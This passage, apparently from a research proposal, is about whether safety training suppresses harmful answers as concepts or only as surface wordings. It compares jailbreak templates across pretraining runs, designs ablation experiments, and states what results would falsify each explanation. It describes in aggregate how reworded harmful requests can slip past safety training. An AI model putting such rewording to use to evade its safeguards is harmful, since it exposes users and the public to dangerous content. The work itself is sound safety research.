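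The ranking of attacks also changed between pretraining runs. The researchers compared 91 jailbreak templates. The most effective template for a given model was also the most effective for another copy from the same run in 67% of pairs, and for a model from a different run on the same data in 27% of pairs.

A result from one checkpoint might therefore be due to chance in its pretraining. If a penalty suppressed reworded hate speech but not reworded weapons instructions, another run might show the reverse. One checkpoint also gives an uncertain estimate of average vulnerability. A single model typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 percentage points, and using three pretraining runs reduced that error to 2.0 points.

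Testing six versions of the training on three pretraining runs, with two orders of examples, would require 36 models. Repeating these with each of the four directions blocked would add 144, for a total of 180, only slightly more than Chang and colleagues trained. Researchers should compare the six versions within each pretraining run, then check whether the differences hold across runs.

However, a study limited to one-billion-parameter models could miss a mechanism that appears only at larger sizes. Orgad and colleagues ran their main pruning experiments on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for models with one billion. Repeating pretraining for larger models is expensive, so a practical design might use many small models and a few larger ones.

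People also need to check the results. The classifier that Chang and colleagues used put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

### Results that would count against each explanation

The concept-level explanation would be wrong for a given model if training made the training answers very unlikely but harmful answers in new wording kept most of their probability. It would also be evidence against this explanation if suppression still transferred to new wording after researchers repeatedly blocked the harmfulness direction, but stopped transferring when they blocked the alarming-word direction.

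The surface-pattern explanation would be wrong if safety training made harmful answers from the held-out categories nearly as unlikely in new wording as in familiar wording, while similar-looking harmless answers stayed as likely as before. The case against it would be stronger if blocking the harmfulness direction ended this transfer and blocking the alarming-word direction didn't.

If both explanations are partly right, the results would be intermediate. For example, blocking the harmfulness direction might remove 60% of the transfer, and blocking the alarming-word direction might remove 30%. An average could also hide differences between kinds of harm. If reworded weapons instructions became unlikely but reworded hate speech didn't, the training would have suppressed something like instructions for wrongdoing, not harm in general.

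The answer may also depend on the training method. Penalizing harmful answers might suppress harm in any wording, while training the model to imitate refusals might suppress only familiar openings of harmful answers. If that difference disappeared when both methods were applied partway through harmful answers, developers could get the same protection by training the model to refuse at those points, without a penalty that risks making it incoherent.
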